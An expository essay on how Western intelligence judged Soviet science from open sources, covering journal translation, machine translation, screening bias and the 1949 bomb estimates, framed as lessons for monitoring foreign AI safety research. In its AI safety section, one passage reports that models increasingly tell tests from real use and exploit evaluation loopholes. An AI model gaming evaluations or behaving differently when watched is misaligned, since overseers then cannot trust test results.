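# Lessons from Cold War monitoring of Soviet science for tracking foreign AI safety research

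## How a country's research is watched from outside, and where errors enter

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to judge Soviet science mostly from outside the country. The Soviet authorities restricted travel, limited their citizens' contact with foreigners and closed their weapons laboratories to visitors. Western governments therefore collected Soviet journals and books, translated part of them, and asked their own scientists what the contents meant. Governments and research institutes now use a similar method to follow other countries' work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, above all China's. This method is called open-source monitoring, which means following a country's activity through material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as journals, books, speeches and company reports.

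A government that watches a rival's research from outside wants a threat assessment, a judgement of what the rival can do and what it intends to do. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, cites a task force's 1948 warning that misjudging an enemy's science could do more immediate and catastrophic harm than failure in any other field of intelligence.

American analysts came to rely on radar stations, spy planes and satellites to track Soviet bombers and missiles, but published papers were often their best evidence about laboratory research. In *Soviet Science and Technology* (1954–55), Sinkov of the US National Security Agency rated Soviet research journals highly as evidence of how many researchers worked in a field, how good they were, how hard the problems were and what equipment the laboratories had. He trusted official statistics much less, because Soviet officials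 preferred percentages to absolute figures and sometimes published the planned number instead of the real one.

Four kinds of error can spoil a judgement based on such material. Selection bias arises when the material an analyst sees is not typical of the whole. Lag is the delay before a piece of research affects a foreign judgement. Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks, plans or organises research as one's own side does. Threat inflation means estimating a danger as greater than the evidence supports.

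### The path of one result

Suppose that in 1953 a metallurgist in Leningrad makes an alloy that keeps its strength at very high temperatures and could be used in power station turbines or jet engines. Several things have to happen before an official in Washington can form an opinion about it, and the first depends on where the metallurgist works. At a closed institute, the result stays in a classified file. Sinkov noted that the Soviet authorities divided secret work so finely that only a few people at the top knew the whole problem, and even a defector could usually describe just one component. Selection bias therefore begins in the laboratory, because the journals carry the work of scientists who were free to publish, and the best metallurgists may not be among them.

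Soviet scientists needed permission to publish even unclassified work. Vladimirov's *Glavlit* describes the agency of that name, which ran Soviet censorship for half a century under a decree that Lenin signed in 1918 as a temporary measure. Officials checked every item before release and, by Sinkov's account, classified far more than their American counterparts did. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* reports that even historians and philologists faced secrecy review until their institutes won the right to decide which works needed it. An American reader who engaged in mirror-imaging, assuming that Moscow hid only what Washington would hide, could mistake an ordinary gap in the literature for a sign of a secret weapon. The practice of clearing papers outlived the Soviet state. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that biologists at Moscow State University were told at a meeting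 that year to get approval for their papers from an office with close ties to the security service. A university official denied that anyone had discussed security vetting and described a regular, decades-old protocol.

Even if the alloy paper clears the censor, Western readers may never see it. Soviet scientists published much of their work in local journals, often with small print runs, and many of these never reached a Western library. *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?*, in The Scientist, gives the share of Soviet articles that appeared in non-Soviet journals as 17% of some 29,300 surveyed in 1984, and the same share in 1987. A Western metallurgist who read only the international journals would have missed about five in six Soviet papers, and would have had no reason to think the rest were typical.

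Acquisition came next, and it depended on what the Soviet side chose to release. Bagnall, writing inside the American intelligence community in 1958, records in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes* that 87 Soviet scientific journals were available in 1952 and 328 by the spring of 1956. Censorship had loosened, but Soviet research had not nearly quadrupled in four years, so anyone who read the increase as a surge in Soviet science would have overestimated the threat.

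Someone then has to choose which research to report. From April 1956 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued a digest twice a month, for which its staff screened all the Soviet scientific periodicals and selected research on atomic energy, guided missiles, electronics and other high-priority subjects. The screening made sense, since no agency could have studied everything. But such a digest would include our alloy as a possible jet-engine material and might leave it out as a part for power stations. An official who read only the digest would get the impression that Soviet science was largely about weapons.

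Translation adds delay. Few Western scientists read Russian, and Soviet journals had stopped printing the English and French abstracts that had helped them. By 1958 American science agencies were paying for cover-to-cover translation of some 30 to 40 journals, meaning that every article was translated, not just a selection. Bagnall found that the professional abstracting services ran six to eighteen months behind the original publication. If clearance and printing had already taken a year, a reader at the slow end of that range would be reading about the Leningrad laboratory as it was two and a half years earlier.

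Finally, an expert reads the paper and explains what it means, usually by comparing it with work at home. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a 1975 article by the intelligence officer Clark, describes how American missile specialists insisted on applying American design ideas to the SS-6, an early Soviet intercontinental missile, and delayed a correct assessment for years. Clark also warned about specialists who had tried an approach, failed, and then felt obliged to say that nobody else could make it work. A metallurgist at an American engine company who had given up on a similar alloy might dismiss the Leningrad result for that reason.

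Mirror-imaging has no fixed direction, which makes it hard to correct for. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, and they expected Soviet planners to share the preference. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review of the declassified record, shows what followed. In 1954 American estimators expected 850 Soviet tanker aircraft by 1959, to refuel bombers on the way to the United States; the Soviet Union never acquired more than about 70. In 1960 the same preference led them to expect 250 launchers for missiles of medium and intermediate range, which could reach Europe but not America. The force grew to 709. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that began as articles for CIA analysts, explains the error as a way of filling gaps: an analyst who does not know how the other side reasons supplies an American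 answer. His example, in the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, is the apparent nuclear test site that American intelligence noticed in South Africa in 1977. Many analysts dismissed it because they could not see what enemy Pretoria would use a bomb against. (In 1976, a year earlier, outside critics had accused the CIA's own analysts of mirror-imaging in their estimates of Soviet strategy.)

Officials take the last step, where threat inflation is most likely. Garthoff describes the reasoning that an underestimate might bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. In December 1957 the estimators allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the true number in 1961 was four. Contractors also had a financial incentive to exaggerate, having learned, as newspapers had, that bad news sells. Clark remembered one who arrived to discuss an analysis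 and opened with "What is it that you want us to prove?" As a result, the alloy that might have gone into a power station could end up in a briefing on Soviet jet engines.

### Capability and intention

A research paper is mostly evidence of what a country can do, rather than what it intends to do. It names the researchers, describes the method and apparatus, and gives a result that other scientists can test, so a laboratory that publishes a sound result almost certainly has the skill to get it. What the state will do with that skill depends on later decisions by people who don't write the papers and who can change their minds. Outsiders could see little even of how Soviet research was being applied. Bagnall recalled that when CIA staff turned to current Soviet journals in the late 1940s, they found a surprising amount about research in progress and virtually nothing about its technical application.

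An estimate of a country's intentions can change while the estimate of its capability stays the same, as happened in 1950. In April the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead its leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau objected. Two months later, under pressure, the CIA dropped that judgement in a revised estimate but kept the same figure for the bombs. Garthoff found more broadly that American estimates of Soviet intentions in those years rested on no concrete intelligence about intentions. They followed the international mood and inferences from communist ideology, which "cut both ways".

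Richard Betts, a Columbia University professor who discussed Garthoff's paper, thought estimates of capability more useful than estimates of intention because forces are easier to observe than motives. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA who also discussed the paper, called trying to assess intentions the biggest trap in the whole business. That seems a little too strong. In June 1988, CIA analysts compared published debates among Soviet military and political figures with classified sources and concluded that the Soviet leadership no longer believed it could win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. They were right, and they reached this conclusion before the intelligence agencies did in their joint formal estimates. Published debates about policy can reveal intentions, but a paper on alloys reveals much less about them.

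### What silence proves

Sometimes a gap is the most striking feature of a country's literature. Clark's rule was that missing evidence cannot show that a programme does not exist, which left analysts almost unable to disprove anything. A colleague of his drew the opposite lesson, deciding that every Soviet satellite had a secret mission and that proof was lacking only because nobody had looked hard enough. Simple arithmetic shows where each was partly right.

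Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, sets out a rule that CIA analysts tried out for weighing one item of evidence at a time:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence changes the odds only when those two chances differ.

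Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden weapons programme in some field, and the country's journals publish nothing on the subject. The analyst thinks this would be 80% likely with a programme, since the authorities would keep its scientists from publishing, and 50% likely without one, because the field is small and perhaps nobody there works on it. Among 100 such countries, 16 of the 20 with a programme would publish nothing, as would 40 of the 80 without one. The chance that a country that publishes nothing has a programme is therefore 16 in 56, or about 29%. The absence of publications raises the analyst's estimate by nine percentage points, but a hidden programme is still less likely than not.

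Suppose instead that the censor suppresses the whole subject whether or not a programme exists. Silence is then equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of a programme stays at 20%. But if a programme would be so large that traces of it would probably leak into print, the analyst might put the chance of silence at 30% with a programme and 60% without one. Silence then lowers the probability of a programme to about 11%.

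All of this depends on two guesses about how the other country handles its secrets, and people guess in line with what they already believe. Zlotnick conceded that analysts would disagree about the figures, though he thought they disagreed just as much when they used words. In 1958–59 the Soviet Union stopped testing intercontinental missiles for a long stretch. US Air Force intelligence thought this meant the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected unsolved technical problems. The two groups assigned opposite likelihoods to the same pause, and their disagreement wasn't settled until 1961, when satellite photographs showed hardly any missiles in place and the CIA, the Army and the Navy turned out to be right.

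### AI safety research, and why a foreign government would follow it

Cold War observers of Soviet science mostly looked for weapons, while those who follow AI safety research abroad are looking for something closer to skill at preventing accidents and abuse. AI safety research here means work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Examples are tests of whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and safeguards that stop it from doing so. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. The report surveys the evidence, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it.

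Alignment is the part of AI safety research aimed at making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. People often blur the two terms in public debate, but a team that keeps criminals from using a model for cyberattacks is doing safety work that isn't alignment, while trying to stop a model from cheating on a user's task is both.

The quality of research matters more here than its volume. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a weak test can pass a dangerous system. The old gap between research and application also remains. A good alignment paper shows that its authors know how to do something, but not whether their employer uses that method on the model it sells.

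A government has practical reasons to want to know how good another country's safety work is. One is that accidents cross borders. If a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, people everywhere can run it with whatever faults its makers missed, and a cyberattack launched with its help can strike any country. Agreements also depend on competent partners, because a promise to test models for dangerous abilities is worth little if the signatory's laboratories cannot build the tests.

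A government's view of its rival's safety work also affects how fast it lets its own companies move. Officials who believe the other side checks its systems properly can wait for their own checks to finish. Those who believe it does not may decide that delay at home adds little safety, since the dangerous system will arrive from abroad anyway. They may then cut their own precautions to stay ahead. A government may therefore enter an unnecessary race if it underrates its rival's safety work, or be unprepared for an accident if it overrates it.

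## Translating Soviet journals, 1945–1966

American intelligence first read about Soviet science in captured wartime files. Before the Second World War ended, a US Army section searched Russian and German documents for information on Soviet military technology, and a joint Army and Navy centre searched Japanese documents for the same purpose. The files soon went out of date, and the CIA offices that took over the work turned to current Soviet scientific journals.

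Bagnall dates the new routine to August 1947. So few journals arrived, and so irregularly, that the staff could write a short abstract of every article and then order full translations of the ones some agency needed. Nobody had to decide in advance which subjects mattered. The routine lasted almost nine years, but the number of available journals became too large for it. That number nearly doubled between 1952 and 1954, to 165, and had nearly doubled again by 1956.

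### Whole journals or priority subjects

The Air Force reacted first. It and the CIA picked 58 journals of prime interest and had staff abstract everything in them. When the joint programme ended in April 1956, the Air Force continued alone. By 1958 it was covering 137 journals, about a third of the roughly 400 Soviet periodicals with scientific content that Americans could get. It sent out each abstract on a card.

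Most other agencies lacked the staff to sort tens of thousands of cards a year and the room to file them. The CIA produced its twice-monthly digest of priority research for them, with news of people and institutes from every field of science. It also compiled a digest on the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of earth science in 1957–58. This second digest appeared under the Commerce Department's name because the CIA did not want to advertise its interest.

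Bagnall was partly answering newspapers that had criticised this work after Sputnik, so he had a reason to defend it. Still, his case against translating all Soviet scientific output is hard to fault. It would have meant translating an estimated 1.5 million pages a year, at a cost of more than six million dollars. There might not have been enough linguists to do it, and analysts could not have handled that much material.

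### The services and their readers

The broadest guide to Soviet publications was the *Monthly Index of Russian Accessions*, in which the Library of Congress listed the title of every Soviet book and article it received. Scientists and analysts could learn from the titles that a paper existed and roughly what it was about, but they needed an abstract, a translation or some Russian to learn more.

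Many of the translations came from the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), which began work in March 1957. Readex's *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) Reports, 1957-1995*, a guide from the company that sells the digitized reports, describes it as a CIA unit placed within the Commerce Department. Government analysts and scientists sent in foreign articles they wanted in English. JPRS passed these to chemists, physicists, economists and other specialists who knew the language and translated part-time from home. All the participating agencies received copies of the translations, and outsiders could subscribe.

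The fullest figures on the JPRS come from ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). The National Academy of Sciences formed ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, in 1964 to advise the government on translation by computer. The JPRS published 38,000 pages in its first sixteen months and 273,449 in fiscal year 1964. Over the same period the scientific and technical share fell from about 70% to 35%, so technical output grew less than the total, from roughly 27,000 pages to 96,000. These figures cover all languages, including Chinese.

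University scientists were more likely to come across Soviet work through the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research. In 1964 it was paying for cover-to-cover translation of 30 journals. Professional societies nominated journals for the foundation to consider. Over twelve years, 19 of the translated journals, including the main Soviet physics titles, found enough buyers to do without the subsidy, but one had a circulation of only 200. The foundation also ran a translation programme in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia, funded with local currency that the United States had earned by selling surplus food. Research scientists in federal agencies chose what to translate, and the programme produced about 250,000 pages between 1959 and 1965.

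The foundation's translated journals appeared 15 to 26 weeks after the Russian issue arrived. When Syracuse University surveyed readers of translated Soviet journals, 1,407 scientists commented on the delay, and about a quarter of the comments were requests for a shorter one.

### What an analyst thought the journals could show

Sinkov was writing in 1954–55, when few Soviet journals were available. The CIA told him it had obtained 86 Soviet periodicals since 1950, some with gaps. He thought this was enough to judge pure science, and he considered Soviet work in mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy and meteorology about level with work in the West.

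Part of his evidence was a survey of Slavic geophysics research by the Air Force's Air Technical Intelligence Center. Its staff examined more than 800 publications, many of them only as abstracts, and looked at the number of facilities, the range and difficulty of the problems and the apparent quality of the researchers. They concluded that Soviet geophysics was comparable to American geophysics and more important than many American specialists had realised.

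Sinkov was undecided about Soviet technology. Captured radio equipment was simple, sturdy and easy to manufacture, but the Soviet press kept complaining about unproductive factories. He compared the evidence to a pair of scales whose pointer would not settle. The journals didn't help him decide, because they published so little about applications.

He also worried about who would read them. American universities required graduate students in science to know two foreign languages, but very few accepted Russian as one. Soviet scientists had easy access to Western publications and used them. Sinkov expected this imbalance to give the Soviet Union a long-term advantage, because less of its research reached the West and Western scientists perhaps paid too little attention to what did.

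### Translation by computer

A computer that could translate Russian would have made up for the shortage of people who could read it. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, led the project with IBM. The company's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), attributed the choice of Russian to the small number of people studying it and the growing pile of untranslated text.

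The system had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how they worked. The dictionary stored word stems and endings separately, each with one or two English equivalents and a set of numerical codes. For example, the stem *ugl-* occurs in the words for both "coal" and "angle", so its entry held both meanings and a code that made the program check the ending. In *ugla* ("of an angle"), the ending *-a* carried the code for the second meaning, so the program picked "angle". The ending also had its own English equivalent, "of", and a code that triggered another rule. The program looked back for a certain marker, did not find it, and put "of" before the noun, producing "of angle".

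IBM announced that the computer had translated more than sixty sentences. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found only twelve in the press reports and wonders whether the organisers cut the demonstration short. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Reporters preferred the few on politics and law. Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that the computer had translated the sentences into good English without human help.

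That was true, but the linguists had written the Russian sentences first and then worked out the codes to translate them. The demonstration proved that a computer could apply such rules, but it showed almost nothing about how well they would work on a page that nobody had prepared for them. Dostert admitted that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He still forecast that computer translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years".

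ALPAC reports that when the Georgetown team tried to produce useful machine translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. By the mid-1960s the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had together spent about $20 million on machine translation research, while the government spent about $13 million a year on all translation.

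From February 1964, the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio translated about 100,000 Russian words a day by computer, with a staff of 43. Correcting the English and reassembling the pages with their figures and equations accounted for over 70% of the cost. Without correction, a passage on space biology referred to "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues", because Russian has one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric.

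ALPAC compared the Air Force's computer with its human competitors:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time from receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer, with human correction | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent papers |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| JPRS | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages, 30 days for 100 |

ALPAC wrote that the JPRS could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, but it was comparing $16 per thousand English words with $36 per thousand Russian words. A Russian text grows by about a third in English, so by ALPAC's own conversion the JPRS charged 60% of the Air Force's cost. The gap was probably wider, since the $36 left out overheads and equipment, but ALPAC did not calculate how much wider.

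Its evidence on quality was better. John Carroll of Harvard, a member of the committee, asked 18 undergraduates who knew no Russian to rate translated sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Three human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and three machine translations averaged 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that the reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study. In 1965, the American Institutes for Research had tested how well readers understood translated physics papers. Readers did 29% worse with the Air Force's uncorrected machine output than with human translations, and 13% worse with the corrected version.

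A third comparison gave weaker evidence. Seven editors ranked ten documents, five from the JPRS and five from the Air Force, and generally preferred those from the JPRS. The difference could have been due to chance, and the lowest-ranked document was a rough draft by a human translator at the Air Force division.

Uncorrected output was cheap, though, at $7.63 per thousand Russian words. ALPAC used a simple formula to ask whether it was worth having:

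saving = C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>M</sub> − W × N × (T<sub>M</sub> − T<sub>H</sub>)

Here C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation per thousand words, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T<sub>M</sub> and T<sub>H</sub> are the hours each reader needs for a thousand words of machine and human translation. ALPAC assumed that a reader's time cost $10 an hour and that a thousand words took 0.16 hours to read in machine translation and 0.08 in human translation. Machine translation then saves $13.97 per thousand words, minus 80 cents for each reader, so it costs more than human translation once there are 18 readers. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of a translation. With 175 readers, machine translation would have cost about $126 more per thousand words.

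But not every copy was necessarily read. ALPAC itself worried about translations that nobody read, and if only ten people had read those 175 copies, the computer would have saved about $6 per thousand words. The formula also leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, which Carroll's ratings suggest would have been common. The committee was right about the machines of its day, though its reason was weaker than its arithmetic implied. Hutchins (1996) adds that the committee considered only the American government and military's need for Russian translation.

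### Was there a shortage of translation?

ALPAC concluded that the United States had no shortage of translators or translations. The JPRS had about 4,000 translators under contract, used some 300 in an average month, and could have doubled its output immediately. Around 500 more translators had registered for work with the Washington employment office. The committee had found no intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translation. It had heard that the use of translations was "analyst-limited", meaning that nobody would have been available to study extra material.

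These figures are convincing evidence that translators were plentiful, but weaker evidence about whether readers got what they needed. Forty-five information offices, mostly in government, had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. When ALPAC asked them again, 25 replied. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. ALPAC treated this as a budget matter unrelated to the supply of translators, which was fair for a committee advising on research into machine translation. For a scientist waiting for a paper, though, a shortage of posts would have had the same effect as a shortage of translators.

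A Defense Department research organisation complained to ALPAC that the available translation services did not cover its subjects in enough depth and were slow to handle special requests. It also thought that many articles in its field did not deserve translation. So the services could be translating too many papers that these readers didn't need and too few that they did.

To show that too much was being translated, ALPAC cited a 1962 study by the Institute for Advancement of Medical Communication. American journals had sent translated Soviet articles to their own referees as if they were ordinary submissions. The referees would have accepted 31% of the articles from a physiology journal, 23% from a biophysics journal and 76% from a cancer journal. ALPAC did not say what share of American submissions the same journals accepted, so it is hard to tell how poor the first two results were. The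 test also suits a scientist looking for good papers better than an intelligence analyst. If Sinkov was right about what journals were good for, a dull paper could still show who was working on a problem and with what equipment.

The weakest part of ALPAC's case is its reliance on requests. The committee argued that services should translate journals that were reliably popular and otherwise wait for someone to ask. An analyst who reads no Russian can only ask for a paper after seeing its title, an abstract or a mention in a digest. If the digest left the paper out and the title was vague, the analyst would not request it, and the committee would have counted this as a lack of demand. The committee conceded that intelligence needs were harder to assess than scientists' needs, then treated the agencies' silence about money as decisive.

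A failure in 1957 suggests that the shortage was of people who knew both Russian and the technical subject. That June, the Soviet amateur radio magazine *Radio* announced that Sputnik would transmit on about 20 and 40 megacycles. Americans were expecting 108 megacycles, the frequency agreed for satellites in the International Geophysical Year. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, a declassified National Security Agency article, calls it regrettable that nobody acted on the announcement and says that probably nobody even noticed it. *Radio* is not among the magazines the article lists as available in full English translation. Someone who knew both radio and Russian could have read the notice in a minute, but spare capacity at a translation service would not have helped unless such a person had first pointed the notice out.

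ALPAC came close to the same view when it recommended that heavy users of translations learn the language. Several studies had found that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less, but the government made little use of the Defense Language Institute's ten-week course in scientific Russian. ALPAC estimated that, for a hypothetical agency with 50 analysts reading 11 million Russian words a year, buying translations would cost 30 to 55% more than employing analysts who could read the originals. The committee was right that hiring more translators would not have solved the main problem. The country was short of experts who could look through a Russian journal and recognise what mattered, and translation could only partly make up for that shortage.

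### What screening did to the sample

Where such experts were scarce, the people who screened journals decided what everyone else saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet scientists publish 10,000 papers in a year, 500 of them on subjects on the CIA's priority list. If a screener includes 80% of those and 2% of the rest in a digest, it will contain 400 priority papers and 190 others. Priority subjects would then make up 68% of the digest, although they are only 5% of the literature.

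A reader who knows the two rates can correct for the distortion. Comparing one year with the next is riskier because the priority list may change. Say the other 9,500 papers include 200 on computers, and the digest mentions four of them. The next year, someone in Washington adds computers to the list. Soviet scientists again publish 200 computer papers, but the digest now reports 160. Anyone following the field through the digest would see a fortyfold increase in Soviet computer research, although only the list had changed.

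Screening by subject also loses papers whose importance isn't yet apparent. Bagnall mentions that analysts were exploring whether they could learn about the Soviet missile industry by combining scraps of information from papers in seemingly unrelated fields. A screener looking for missile research would have discarded those papers. The Air Force's cards suited this work better because they covered every article in a journal, but the Air Force had chosen the journals for their intelligence interest.

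Translation also followed American interests. The JPRS translated what government specialists asked for, and the National Science Foundation supported journals that American societies nominated. A Soviet speciality that few Americans worked in was therefore likely to have no sponsor, however good the work was. The Air Force's geophysics survey was a better way to judge a field because its staff set out to cover the whole subject. They came to rate Soviet work more highly than many American specialists did.

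The *Monthly Index* listed everything the Library of Congress received, so an analyst could easily have counted the titles in each field and compared the proportions with those in the digest. The comparison would have revealed the screener's preferences but not the Soviet censor's, because the index did not include papers that never left the Soviet Union.

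## The atomic bomb and Sputnik, 1949–1957

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) records that only five days earlier the CIA had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Members of Congress accused the agency of failure, and they had a strong case. They accused it again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, but this case was weak because the CIA had said in March that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year.

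### Why the CIA expected the bomb in 1953

Many of the CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, which had built the American bomb. They hoped to follow the Soviet project mainly through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war. The interior ministry ran the new nuclear plants, and *Cold War Atomic Intel* notes that the closed cities around them did not appear on maps. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

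The analysts fell back on things they thought they could measure from outside, such as uranium reserves and industrial capacity. In October 1946 they first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that this was "at best educated guesswork". Over the next two years they moved towards the later, less accurate end of that range. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman that July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Burr (2009) found that the agency's analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. By then a US Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska had caught radioactive debris from the explosion on its filters.

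The later date depended heavily on uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet plants often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing ore. Steury thinks confidence in these controls probably explains why the expected date moved back to 1953. In July 1948 the CIA decided that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build but did not change the expected date of the first one, which is odd if uranium was the main obstacle.

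Better evidence was coming from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the works had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by the analyst Lowenhaupt, describes how his office worked out what the calcium was for. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the works had to distil it. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers then showed three rail cars of calcium going to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A German physicist had gone there for a job interview and learned that a team was producing uranium on a large scale. The Soviet authorities let him go home, and he fled to the West.

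The CIA's estimators considered the calcium and explained it away, although Burr writes that they failed to consider it. In June 1947 they inferred from the calcium shipments that the Soviet Union was building two large reactors. They thought known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, so they concluded that it was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this judgement "hubris". The calcium and ore evidence conflicted again in mid-1949. The distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but estimates based on ore gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts again trusted the ore figures. Soviet miners had been working usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

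### American experience and missing facts

The CIA told Truman in 1948 that it had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project Soviet progress. American experience seems to have offered quite a good timeline, although Steury concludes that it did not offer a valid one. The Americans started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945, about thirty-one and a half months later. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that Soviet scientists had just reached the American position of December 1942 and would continue at the American pace, which put the first Soviet test in January 1950. But the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

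Such a close match must be partly luck, since the Soviet project had poorer ore than the American one and a good deal of stolen information. Still, it shows that the earliest date was wrong mainly because the analysts did not know when the reactor had started. They had a clue, because the Bitterfeld works had received new, much more realistic purity requirements for the calcium in February 1947. Soviet scientists had learned from the working reactor what purity they needed, but the analysts thought the scientists had been testing a partial mock-up. *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Kramish 1957), a study for the research organisation RAND, still wrongly dated the first Soviet chain reaction to 1947.

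Mirror-imaging misled the analysts more when they tried to guess the type of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs from ordinary uranium needs very pure graphite or heavy water to slow down neutrons. The Soviet Union used graphite for its first plutonium. In July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department reported that there was proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even a rumour of suitable graphite. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, he wrote, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He also had evidence of a finished plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium, but thought the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done.

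The calcium could have corrected this mistake too. Uranium for a graphite reactor has to be much purer than uranium for a heavy-water one, and the Bitterfeld calcium was pure enough for a graphite reactor. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had drawn this conclusion. He supposed that the analysts had been thinking of their own country, where scientists used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor.

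The CIA also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two. Without that help, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. That is not before the CIA's earliest date, but the CIA's most probable date would still have been about two to three years late. Missing facts can therefore explain the error in the earliest date. They explain much less of the error in the most probable date, because by 1947 the analysts had good evidence that their uranium figures were too low.

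The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that October that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". The chairman responded by reading out the forecast of mid-1953. Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, had already complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" caused by relying on prewar geology. Soviet secrecy had cut off the literature, but Machle was right that the worst mistake was in how experts interpreted the evidence they did get.

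### What the journals could have shown

Hardly anyone had touched the older Soviet journals. Two RAND researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, later went through the issues at the Library of Congress. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported their finding that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 had been as advanced as any in the world. In 1940, for example, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had shown that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, which good American experimenters had tried and failed to prove. The two Soviet physicists worked in the Moscow subway to shield their equipment from cosmic rays. Ruggles and Kramish thought Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb "took them so long".

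Reading those papers in 1946 would have done much to correct the prediction by Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, as reported in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. It would have done less to correct the CIA's estimate, because the analysts' main doubt was about uranium, and physics papers from 1940 could not show what miners were finding in the Urals.

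In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, he concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet nuclear research and build a bomb.

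The inference worked because the papers had been appearing and then stopped. Researchers were unlikely to lose interest in a subject that had just produced so many discoveries, so silence was much more likely with a secret programme than without one. Flerov had also made a discovery that American physicists would normally have tried to repeat or dispute. Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, as saying that "the complete lack of any American response" to it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb. The evidence was not conclusive, since American physicists might have moved to other war work, as Soviet physicists had after the German invasion.

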